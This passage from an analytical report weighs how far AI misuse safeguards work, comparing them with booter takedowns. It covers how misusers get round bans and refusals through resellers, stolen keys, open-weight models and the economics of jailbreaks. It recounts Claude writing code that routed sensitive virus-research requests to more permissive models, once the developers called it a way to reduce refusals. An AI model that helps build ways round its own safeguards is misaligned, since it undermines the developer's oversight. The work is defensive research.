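Attacks on British targets had been rising for a year when the campaign began, then stopped rising until a few months after it ended. Attacks on American targets kept rising throughout. Collier and colleagues infer that the advertisements kept new customers out of the market, without necessarily changing the behaviour of existing ones. If young people had bought attacks from a booter they found some other way, attacks should have kept rising.

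These results are impressive for such a small campaign. In the campaign's first full month, Google showed the advertisements about 12,700 times and users clicked on them 517 times. But the results come from only one country, Britain, where police were also visiting the homes of people they suspected of using booters.

Later campaigns had less convincing results. Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, studied seven campaigns in six European countries and compared them with countries that had no campaign. Attacks fell by 36 per cent during the Portuguese campaign, but rose by 30 per cent during one of the three Dutch ones. The other five evaluations, including one for another Dutch campaign, showed no significant change. Moneva and Leukfeldt suggest that the home visits may explain some of Britain's apparent success.

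National campaigns are hard to evaluate because attackers and victims often live in different countries. In records from one booter, about 48 per cent of attacks on Dutch targets came from the Netherlands. If that is typical, a campaign that stopped one in ten Dutch attackers would cut attacks on Dutch targets by only about 5 per cent. Weekly attack counts vary so much that researchers would probably miss a change of that size.

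Randomised trials of warning messages provide stronger evidence about cause and effect. Australian researchers set up a realistic men's fitness website with advertisements for fictitious pornography sites. People who clicked on an advertisement either went straight to the entrance page or saw a warning first. For legal and ethical reasons, the researchers advertised "barely legal" pornography as a stand-in for sexual images of children.

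In *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users*, Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2021) tested four warnings on 419 people. Of those who saw no warning, 73 per cent tried to enter the site, compared with 48 per cent of those warned that viewing the material might be illegal and lead to arrest.

In *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022) instead used a fictitious site that offered 528 people free pornography if they uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. Sixty per cent of those shown no warning tried to enter, compared with 43 per cent of those shown a written warning about sharing images of people who look under 18, and 38 per cent of those whose warning included a cartoon of an arrest. The difference between the two warnings could easily be due to chance.

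Warnings can work without threatening people. In a third trial, with 474 people, *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024) found that messages with a therapeutic theme also worked. Three-quarters of people who saw no warning tried to enter, compared with 35 to 47 per cent of those who saw one of the three messages.

CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime prevention programmes, gives these warnings its top rating, "Effective". That seems fair if the aim is to keep someone off a particular site. But the researchers measured only whether people clicked to enter, so a warning would have counted as a success even if someone who turned back visited another site five minutes later.

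The participants had also come across an advertisement on a fitness website. Someone who has spent an hour looking for illegal images is presumably harder to dissuade. The trials are therefore most relevant to people who are curious or tempted by an easy opportunity, and even among these participants, a large minority ignored the warnings.

### One supplier, many customers

Booters are an example of crime as a service, in which a supplier does the technical work for customers who couldn't do it themselves. Suppose police seize the address of a booter with 2,000 customers, and its operator spends 20 hours getting it running again. That is 36 seconds of work per customer. If each customer had to build an attack tool, most would never manage it.

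An obstacle that would stop nearly every customer may therefore prevent very little crime if one supplier can overcome it for all of them. To have a larger effect, a measure has to stop suppliers or make them harder for customers to find, trust or pay. This helps explain why closing a section of Hack Forums reduced attacks for longer than seizing Webstresser did. The closure removed the place where customers compared booters and sellers advertised them, although it didn't shut any booters down.

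Suppliers often depend on other suppliers. Webstresser sold attack capacity to smaller booters, and several of these seem to have disappeared when it closed. After the seizures of December 2022, Vu and colleagues recorded the requests that customers' and resellers' programs were still sending to the seized sites. Ten booters received 97 per cent of these requests. Such concentration gives police an obvious target, but closing the largest booters may not have a lasting effect, since others replaced Webstresser's capacity within weeks.

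Some suppliers provide a service that needs constant maintenance. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (2026) examines six years of discussions on exploit.in, a Russian-language crime forum, about tools that disguise malware to get it past antivirus software. Antivirus companies keep learning to recognise the disguises, so customers pay for the tool and for regular updates. A few people are especially important to this market because they connect buyers with sellers and vouch for them. Removing one of these people might disrupt the market more than arresting several ordinary sellers, though the study didn't test this.

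Police can also try to make customers distrust suppliers. Around the time of the December 2022 seizures, the National Crime Agency ran fake booters that let people register and then warned them that they were breaking the law. The sites received only about 7,000 visits in two months. But *Taking Down Booters*, a post on the Cambridge security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper, argues that their existence gave customers a reason to suspect every other booter. Some Hack Forums users did warn one another about the fake sites.

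Sellers in an illicit market can lose money even if the market stays open. *How to Disrupt a Market* (2026) reports an online experiment that tested sabotaging a market by interfering with either sellers' ratings or the delivery of goods. Disrupting some deliveries made the market less efficient and reduced sellers' earnings. Real criminal suppliers might respond in ways the experiment didn't allow, such as offering refunds. After the 2022 seizures, booters extended customers' subscriptions to make up for lost time.

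When customers and suppliers do move, they may become harder to find. In *A ten-year review of the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre*, Pankow, Hutchings and Clayton (2025) report that activity on crime forums has declined, with evidence that people have moved to short-lived chat channels. Beginners may have more trouble finding a supplier in these channels, which are also harder for researchers and police to watch.

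### The closest comparison with hosted AI models

A hosted AI model, which runs on the developer's computers, is like a booter in that both let people do things beyond their own technical ability, often for a monthly fee. But an AI developer tries to get rid of criminal customers, while a booter's operator wants them and hurries to reopen after a police raid. Booters are a better comparison for chatbots that criminals sell to one another, or for people who sell working jailbreaks.

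The AI developer is more like PayPal, which had a huge number of lawful customers, noticed that some accounts belonged to booters, and closed them. The booters lost a convenient way to complete one step of the crime script and had to find a substitute. The low share of vDOS customers who switched to Bitcoin suggests that even a modest inconvenience can put off many casual offenders.

However, switching to Bitcoin meant learning an unfamiliar system, while a second chatbot works much like the first. Some misusers can also avoid switching by buying access to another account. Those who download an open-weight model have a substitute that nobody can seize or update remotely. Police can at least interrupt a booter, because it needs working servers, a web address and customers who can find it.

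Police usually seize booters in a single operation and then move on, whereas a developer can keep its filters running and improve them every week. A well-maintained safeguard may therefore stay useful for longer than booters take to recover, although misusers will keep adapting too.

AI models also differ more in quality than booters do. A teenager who wants to interrupt somebody's game for ten minutes can get much the same result from any working booter. Almost any model can write the short, polite message a fraudster needs, but a hacker who needs an agent to navigate an unfamiliar network may lose a great deal by switching to a weaker model.

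## Where do people go when an AI model refuses or bans them?

People's next step depends partly on whether the developer banned their account or the model refused their request. A banned user can keep using the same model under a new name, while someone whose request was refused needs a jailbreak, a milder request or another source of help.

This table lists the main substitutes for a leading hosted model. Most entries are rough judgements, because few researchers have compared the options directly.

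| Substitute | Cost | Skill needed | Capability lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another company's hosted model | Little or nothing, and a few minutes to sign up | None | Little, if it is also a leading model and agrees to help |
| A weaker model from the same company | Nothing extra | None | Often a year or more of progress |
| Resold or stolen access | Often less than the official price, but the seller may be a thief | Little to buy it, a fair amount to steal it | None, though the model still refuses the same requests |
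| An open-weight model | Free to download, but the hardware costs money | Some computing knowledge | About three months of progress for the best models, up to a year for those that fit on a home computer |
| A criminal AI tool | A subscription, which may buy nothing | Little | Often a lot |
| A human expert | High fees and the risk of betrayal | Enough to find one and judge the work | Speed and scale, but not necessarily quality |
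| Ordinary search | Hours of reading | Enough to understand and adapt the results | Tailored advice and automation |
| Giving up | Whatever the crime would have brought | None | All of it |

### Returning under another name

The simplest response to a ban is to open a new account. People who need many accounts, or who live where a company doesn't offer its models, often go through a reseller. Anthropic found one reseller's relay through which more than a dozen unrelated customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a matter of days. The reseller dealt with the obstacles for its customers, as a booter's operator does.

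Large operations keep spare accounts. According to Anthropic, the Chinese technology company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers as training data. When Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. A fraud gang could prepare for bans in the same way, though probably on a smaller scale.

Stolen access costs the thief nothing, and the developer's records show the owner's name instead of the thief's. The activist who attacked European political parties ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Another hacker, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020, stole keys from an AI company and then attacked about thirty more such companies in roughly four days. This hacker wanted access to an unreleased Claude model and tried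 more than a dozen ways to get it, but all failed.

People who can't steal a key can buy one, but the seller may cheat them. One group advertised cheap access to Claude and secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' Claude logins, which the group sold to other resellers. Frauds like this might put some misusers off resellers altogether, just as fake booters made customers suspicious of real ones.

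People use resold and stolen access to get around bans, identity checks and regional restrictions. This access doesn't make the model refuse less, so a misuser whose requests Claude refuses still has to find a jailbreak or another model.

### Sending refused requests elsewhere

Trying another company's model takes a few minutes and no skill. The Telegram hacker in the Cisco Talos logs switched by hand, but software can do it automatically.

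Anthropic describes a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic's investigators found that the platform's developers had built a fallback that used a competitor's model for sensitive requests Claude would refuse.

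Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days. The developers then changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models. They also wrote a test that failed if a sensitive request reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code, after the developers described the job as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

With a fallback like this, a refusal barely hinders the user, who may not even notice it. The second model only has to handle the requests that the first one refuses. Suppose a crime involves ten tasks, and a leading model refuses one of them. The offender can use the leading model for the other nine and a weaker, more permissive one for the tenth. If the tenth task is writing a short threatening message, the offender loses very little by switching. If it is the hardest part of a break-in, the weaker model may fail, which could make the other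 nine tasks useless.

The scientists on this platform may not have been misusers. Anthropic doesn't claim that they intended harm, and research on dangerous viruses can lead to vaccines as well as weapons. But the same fallback would work for somebody who did intend harm.

A refused user can also ask the same model for something less blatant. A Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. When Claude refused, the propagandist attributed the material to anonymous sources instead. This may have been less dangerous for those people, but the propaganda continued.

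### Making do with a weaker model

A second biology case in the same report is the best evidence that safeguards can make a model less useful even to a user who doesn't leave. A researcher in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals. Over several weeks, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about planning experiments and analysing data.

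Anthropic's filters blocked this kind of work on its stronger models, so all of it was done on two of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models gave limited help, mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design, and much less than a stronger model would have given.

Anthropic is assessing its own safeguards and would like to find that they worked. Outsiders can't check its assessment because the company has, understandably, withheld the researcher's identity and the details of the work. Anthropic also sees only what the researcher did with Claude. If the researcher took the harder questions to another company's model, the total uplift from AI could have been much greater. Someone who sends thousands of messages also presumably finds the answers useful.

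The filters didn't confine everybody to weak models. One customer of the reseller's relay used Opus 5, a much stronger model, to draft a whole grant application in about an hour. The application was for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The filters allowed this because the proposed research was about weakening a virus and had obvious medical uses. But knowing which genes weaken a virus when removed could also help somebody who wants to preserve or strengthen it.

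Anthropic also reports that only one of its misuse cases involved its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes. Stronger safeguards on these models may be the main reason. However, the general public couldn't use the Mythos models, and Fable 5 had been available only since about June, near the end of the period the report covers.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models free misusers from bans, but even the best of them are weaker than the best closed models.

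Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured in days how far open-weight models trail closed ones. For each leading open-weight model, he looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same overall benchmark score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

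The gap grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when it came out on 4 November.

The gap in hacking ability seems to be larger. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, compared models on an index of cybersecurity skills. The top open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after this comparison, so the gap may have narrowed.

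*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, got a similar result with slightly older models. It put the gap between leading open-weight models and the frontier at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

All these figures depend on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trail by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions but by eight to ten months on those with private ones. This may be because developers of open-weight models train them, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public questions. If so, a misuser with an unusual task may lose more by switching than the headline figures suggest.

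The largest open-weight models need far more memory than a home computer has. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best AI systems within a year. Misusers must therefore either rent servers, which lets them run the newest open-weight models but leaves a record of payment, or use their own computer, which is more private but may leave them up to a year behind the best systems.

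Open-weight models also tend to have weak safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai. But the non-profit SaferAI reached a similar conclusion about the previous version, GLM-5.2, which refused none of the hacking or biology tasks that SaferAI set (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

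An open-weight model can be affordable for serious criminals but too expensive for casual misusers. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model produced working attacks on six versions of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. That is a small expense for an extortion gang but a lot of money for a teenage prankster.

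### When a few months matter

A gap of three or six months between closed and open-weight models matters only if the misuser's task needs a recent capability. Closed models could write a convincing scam email years ago, and open-weight models that anybody can download can now do the same. Even a perfect safeguard on the newest closed model wouldn't take this ability away from fraudsters.

If the gap stays constant, the time that a perfect safeguard on closed models can buy is roughly:

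remaining delay = gap − time since closed models first gained the ability

Suppose open-weight models trail closed models by six months. If closed models gained a capability one month ago, a safeguard can keep it from misusers for about five more months. If they gained it a year ago, open-weight models probably have it already.

The gap between open-weight and closed models already seems to make little difference for ordinary work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) concludes that either kind can do a job that takes a person less than eight hours. It finds that closed models can also handle jobs of eight to twelve hours, and that open-weight models reach that level about four months later. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, so it has a reason to emphasise the strengths of open-weight models. Its chief technology officer told Axios, in *AI race splits in two as China wages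 open-weight insurgency* (2026), that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. If a fraudster's work is equally routine, an open-weight model may be their first choice rather than a fallback.

Recent attacks are consistent with this. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It said that the spread of ready-made hacking frameworks, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", had made attacks faster and cheaper. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, so they may not have needed the newest models.

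The statement is good evidence that attackers now use these substitutes, but not that they do so because of safeguards. Some may have tried a leading model first and been refused. Others may have chosen an open-weight model because it was cheaper, or because the framework they downloaded worked well with it.

It is less clear whether people can switch to open-weight models for tasks at the limit of what models can do. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated attacks on its own, and gave access only to selected defenders. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that open-weight models had come too close to Mythos for such restrictions to matter much. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when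 it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and Fasano and colleagues accept that it shares Mythos Preview's ability to build complete attacks without human help. So the restriction on Mythos Preview kept this ability from most attackers for about four months. In that time, defenders with access to the model found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Uren is right that restricting one model can't keep an ability away from criminals for long, but a delay of a few months can still be valuable, mainly if defenders use it to repair software.

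### Tools, experts and search engines

Misusers can also do without a general-purpose AI model. Criminal AI tools are one substitute, though Hughes and colleagues found that forum users mostly preferred mainstream products. People who buy a criminal tool that turns out to be worthless also can't easily go to the police.

A human expert can be better than any model at a difficult task, and can notice when the customer has asked for the wrong thing. But experts are expensive and slow. If a programmer charges $50 an hour and needs 40 hours to write a piece of malware, the customer pays $2,000 before stealing anything. The programmer may also refuse, cheat the customer or talk to the police. Booters (services that knock websites offline for a fee) and other criminal services are cheaper, but only for common jobs.

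Search engines are free, rarely refuse anything, and lead to guides, ready-made scripts and forums where other people answer questions. Beginners often do better with a tested script than with a chatbot's code, so losing the chatbot may not reduce what they can do and may even increase it. Search is a much poorer substitute for a model that can write 10,000 different messages or work through an unfamiliar network overnight, because the user then has to do most of the work.

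### Counting harm against the substitutes

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues developed the idea of marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued that assessors of an open-weight model should count only the harm it adds to what closed models, search engines and other existing technology already allow, and should take existing defences into account. For example, a model that writes phishing emails adds less risk if spam filters would stop most of them. They reviewed research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found too little evidence to make this comparison properly.

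The same reasoning applies to safeguards on closed models. Suppose a gang can defraud 100 people a month with a leading closed model, 90 with an open-weight model and 40 without AI. Compared with no AI, the closed model adds 60 victims a month. But if a safeguard shuts the gang out, the gang will switch to the open-weight model, so the safeguard prevents only 10 frauds a month. For a harder crime, the figures might be 100, 20 and 10, and the same safeguard would prevent 80 crimes a month.

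This comparison can make each developer's contribution look small. In the first example, removing only the open-weight model prevents no fraud, because the gang uses the closed one. Removing only the closed model prevents 10 frauds, but removing both prevents 60. Each developer could truthfully say its own model makes little difference, even though the two models together more than double the number of victims. Marginal risk is therefore useful to a developer estimating what its own safeguard will achieve, but it is a poor guide for a government that can make rules for the whole industry.

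The baseline also changes as new models are released. If each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release may seem acceptable compared with what people can already use, while the total danger keeps growing. A government worried about this could compare new models with what was available on a fixed date, as well as with the latest substitutes. Both comparisons are valid, but the first measures how much the danger has grown since that date, while the second measures how much the new model adds.

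### How many people give up?

Nobody has measured what share of blocked misusers quit, and a developer's own records can't settle the question.

Suppose a developer blocks 1,000 misusers and 700 of them disappear from its records. If 600 of the 700 found a substitute that works equally well, the safeguard stopped 100 people. If only 100 found one, it stopped 600. The developer's records would be the same in both cases.

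Displacement is probably less common than published cases suggest, because a person who gives up after one refusal leaves investigators almost nothing to report. The booter studies and the trials of warning messages suggest that many casual offenders stop when they meet a small obstacle, at least for a while.

Researchers could learn more by interviewing people whom developers have banned or police have caught, as Bennett and Wright did with burglars. They could also follow forum users who complain about a refusal and record what those users try next. Both methods would miss people who never post and never get caught.

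## What does a jailbreak cost, and who has to pay it?

When a model refuses someone's request, they can look for a jailbreak instead of switching to a substitute. Researchers have started to measure how much money, computing power and expert time this takes. They mostly measure what it takes to discover a new jailbreak, but many misusers don't need to discover one because they can copy someone else's.

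### The cost in dollars

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, estimated the cost of finding a "universal" jailbreak, which works on most harmful requests of a particular kind. Their study, for the safety research organisation FAR.AI, covered cyberattacks and four kinds of weapon. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the 72 requests about one kind of harm. The researchers tried 1,000 random combinations of known methods, plus 500 combinations chosen by an experienced tester. Their estimate is roughly:

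cost = price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate

The price per attempt is what the developer charges for running the model. The number of candidates an attacker has to try depends on how many of them work and how different the working ones are from each other. Ten versions of the same trick count as one weakness, so the estimated number of candidates is higher than it would be for ten different tricks. The number of attempts per candidate depends on how sure the attacker wants to be that a jailbreak is reliable and how quickly they drop unpromising candidates.

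Suppose trying a candidate jailbreak on one request costs 20 cents, and one candidate in 50 works. The attacker tries each candidate on eight requests, then tries the promising ones, say one in 20, on another 95. That averages 12.75 attempts per candidate, so finding a working jailbreak takes about 640 attempts and costs about $128. An attacker who tried every candidate on all 103 requests would spend $1,030.

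The table gives the estimates for the four newest models in the study, which the researchers tested in summer 2026.

| Kind of harm | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | Over $14,200 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | Over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | Over $14,200 |
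| Cyberattacks | $206 | $581 | Over $14,200 |

The researchers give the cost as "over $14,200" because they found no universal jailbreak. The figure is a statistical lower limit, and it would have been higher if they had searched longer without success. If 1,000 candidates all fail, for example, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 work, so an attacker would need to try more than 300 on average.

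A company can protect a model well against one kind of harm and badly against the others. The expert's candidates included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 but none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many weaknesses as Grok 4.3 or more.

Skill reduces the number of candidate jailbreaks an attacker has to try. Against Grok 4.5, 77 per cent of the expert's candidates were universal for at least one kind of harm, compared with 6 per cent of the random ones. An attacker with the expert's knowledge would therefore need one or two tries on average, compared with about 16 for one choosing at random.

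The dollar figures are better for ranking models than for predicting what a misuser will spend. Dividing total spending by the number of jailbreaks found gives $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Changing only the number of quick checks per candidate moves Grok's median cost from $122 to $925, although the ranking stays the same. None of these figures includes the attacker's time or the cost of building the testing software.

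### The cost in computing power

Fees also change whenever a developer changes its prices. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) instead counts the calculations computers perform during an attack. It tracks how the share of harmful requests on which the attack has succeeded grows with computation, and records how much computation it takes to reach 50 per cent.

In their example, an attacker asks two models for a defamatory article. One complies immediately, while the other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth try. If a test allows ten tries, both have an attack success rate of 100 per cent, but the second takes ten times as much effort.

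That example is hypothetical, but the researchers also found real differences between models with similar success rates. One attack that needs little computation succeeded on 99 per cent of requests to the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 94 per cent of requests to the largest one they tested. Reaching 50 per cent with this attack took 2.8 times as much computation on the larger model as on the smaller one. With an attack that needs much more computation, the larger model took 20 times as much. A sensible attacker would choose the first attack, so 2.8 is the better estimate of how much harder the larger model is to jailbreak.

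The computation needed for a jailbreak also varied about fivefold between kinds of harm on a single model that had received extra safety training. Harassment took the most and cybercrime the least.

But even a tenfold difference hardly matters when the amount of computation is tiny. Running a low-computation attack on 200 requests, with up to ten tries each, took the researchers between 30 and 60 minutes on one graphics card, or at most 18 seconds per request. They tested only small open-weight models, whose safeguards a misuser can remove anyway. Measuring attacks this way would be more useful for large hosted models, but outsiders seldom know how much computation those use.

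### The cost in expert time

Specialists at the UK AI Security Institute attack models and record how long it takes them. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. The specialists needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the older model and more than seven hours on the newer one.

This fortyfold increase partly reflects a difference between the tasks. The specialists spent ten minutes using a publicly known weakness against the older model, but seven hours developing a new jailbreak for the newer one. If the new jailbreak had leaked, other people might also have needed only ten minutes, until the developer blocked it.

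In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, the head of the testing team, reports that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The time also ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours between different companies' models. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric".

The time experts need to find a jailbreak doesn't seem to have risen much since then. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the Institute developed a universal jailbreak for hacking requests on GPT-5.5 in six hours. The security company Penligent reports that the Institute found such jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's release, some within hours. Safeguards may still have improved, since Davies says that his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress. The same six hours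 may therefore now involve much better tools. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the team using custom software to send a model thousands of automated prompts.

These results also show the limits of the dollar estimates. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but they left out attacks that adapt to a model's answers. If an expert charges $200 an hour, six hours cost $1,200, less than a tenth of $14,200. The $1,200 doesn't include the work that went into the expert's tools.

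Developers also spend money finding jailbreaks, so that they can block them first. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated searches. At $2 an hour, that would cost more than $1.4 million.

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, seems harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in a set of hacking jailbreak tests, and Sol refused 59 per cent. Somebody who picked attacks from this set at random would need about 12 tries on average to succeed against Astra and two or three against Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that attacker models generated the fixed set of test prompts specifically to beat earlier GPT models, so the real improvement may be smaller.

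### Are jailbroken answers any good?

A jailbreak may also make the model's answers worse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, wanted to measure this loss, but it is hard to check whether instructions for a bomb would work. They therefore made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, then jailbroke the models and checked the answers. They define the loss as:

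loss = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ normal accuracy

If a model normally gets 90 questions in 100 right but only 45 when jailbroken, the loss is 50 per cent.

The worst jailbreak reduced accuracy in mathematics by 92 per cent, while a few barely reduced it. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, accuracy fell by up to 26 per cent. Larger Llama models lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones, which gave defenders some reason to hope that jailbroken answers would stay poor as models improved.

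Later results have weakened that hope. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using multiple-choice science questions. The average loss of accuracy was 33.1 per cent for Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7 per cent for Opus 4.6 at its highest effort setting. One reason is that many jailbreaks make a request harder to understand, and stronger models are better at understanding it anyway. The jailbreak that was best at evading Anthropic's filters reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2 per cent.

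The two studies tested models of different ages, and they also differed in their jailbreaks and scoring. Nikolić and colleagues used jailbreaks from academic papers, some of which reword the question and may lose part of its meaning. Zhu and colleagues mostly used jailbreaks from experienced testers. They also tried ten ways of asking each set of questions and counted only the best result. A skilled attacker might do the same, but a beginner probably wouldn't, so beginners may lose more than these averages suggest.

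Jailbreaks also seem to reduce performance more on harder tasks. The average loss across all the models was about 22 per cent on the test that required the most reasoning and 12 per cent on the one that required the least. Zhu and colleagues found an average loss of 40 per cent in a preliminary experiment with a task for an AI agent. But Penligent reports that the Institute's jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 appeared to preserve its performance on hacking tests. These findings are compatible, because some jailbreaks can reduce performance much less than the average, and an attacker needs only one of them.

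The size of the loss matters most when a misuser has a good substitute. Suppose a leading model can complete 80 tasks in 100, and an open-weight model that refuses nothing can complete 65. If a jailbreak reduces the number of tasks the leading model completes by 7.7 per cent, to about 74, it may be worth the trouble. If it reduces the number by 40 per cent, to 48, the misuser would do better with the open-weight model.

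Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic advise developers not to rely on this loss when arguing that a model is safe to release. That seems right for skilled misusers. A beginner who can't tell which part of an answer is wrong may still fail because of a few errors, but that is a weak safeguard against someone who can ask an expert or try again.

### Sharing the cost

If a jailbreak costs C to find and n people share the cost before the developer blocks it, each of them pays:

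cost per person = C/n + a

Here a is the cost of getting the jailbreak, including time spent searching forums and the risk of paying for one that doesn't work.

Suppose a jailbreak costs $6,000 to find and $20 to get, and 50 people a day get it until the developer patches the weakness. The last column of the table gives the cost for someone who buys each new jailbreak the day it appears so that they always have a working one.

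| Time until the patch | People sharing the cost | Cost per person | Cost for 30 days' access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 100 | $80 | $1,200 |
| 10 days | 500 | $32 | $96 |
| 60 days | 3,000 | $22 | $11 |

The discoverer's cost is the same in every row, but 30 days' access costs about 110 times as much when a patch takes two days as when it takes 60. Faster patches leave fewer people to share the cost and force each person to replace the jailbreak more often.

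Making jailbreaks harder to find has much less effect if patches are slow. Suppose better safeguards raise the cost of discovery tenfold, to $60,000. If the developer takes 60 days to patch a jailbreak, each person's cost rises from $22 to $40. If it takes two days, each person's cost rises from $80 to $620. A developer that measures only the cost of discovery would report the same tenfold improvement in both cases.

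Forum users complain that jailbreaks stop working within days, which suggests that developers can patch popular ones quickly. But a patch may block one version of a jailbreak without fixing the underlying weakness. Timm and colleagues expect exact copies of published jailbreaks to work poorly because developers block them, but found that attackers can adapt the ideas behind them. If a new version costs only $600 to develop, 30 days of access costs $390 instead of $1,200 when patches take two days.

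Outsiders can't always check a patch. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after the Institute reported its jailbreak, but The Decoder reports that the Institute couldn't verify the final version. Developers can't patch an open-weight model on the user's own computer, so more and more people can use the same jailbreak, and the cost per person falls towards a.

Actual prices may be far from C/n. Researchers and hobbyists often publish jailbreaks for recognition, in which case misusers pay nothing towards the discovery. A seller without competitors can charge much more than C/n. A gang that keeps a jailbreak to itself pays the whole cost, but the developer may take longer to notice it. So n and the patch time depend on each other, because a jailbreak that thousands of people use is easier to detect.

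Misusers can't share every cost, because each needs an account and risks losing it. OpenAI has also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as high risk, so a jailbreak that works for its discoverer may fail for a customer with a suspicious history. Safeguards like these raise a for every user, even when one person has already paid C.

### From expert testers to ordinary misusers

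Most ordinary misusers would need far more time than an expert to find a universal jailbreak. The Institute expects this of novices, and Timm and colleagues warn that their estimate is "not an absolute price" for attackers who lack their software. If somebody spends $102 on model fees and three weeks building the software, the fees are only a small part of what the jailbreak took. Criminals also presumably worry more about account bans and the police than official testers do.

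But ordinary misusers often need much less than the tests require. A person who wants one fraudulent letter needs a jailbreak to work only once, and doesn't have to run 103 tests before using it. Many of the hackers in the Cisco Talos logs got help just by claiming to have permission. The Institute also found that models answer some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

The most thorough tests concentrate on weapons and hacking, where developers have invested most in safeguards. Davies's ten-minute figure is probably a better guide than his five-hour figure to how long a jailbreak for fraud or harassment takes, although it is still the time an expert needed.

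The cost of discovering a jailbreak matters most for people who can't use a shared one. They may want to keep their work secret, or need help with something that popular jailbreaks don't cover. For most others, the cost of getting an existing jailbreak probably matters more, but none of these studies measured it.

Misusers also differ in whether they would rather spend money or time. A teenager may be unable to spend $300 but happy to spend 30 evenings on forums, while a fraud gang may prefer to pay $300 and start work the same day. A safeguard that doubles the time needed to find a jailbreak but leaves the price of a ready-made one unchanged would hinder the teenager much more than the gang.

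## How much harm does a more costly jailbreak prevent?

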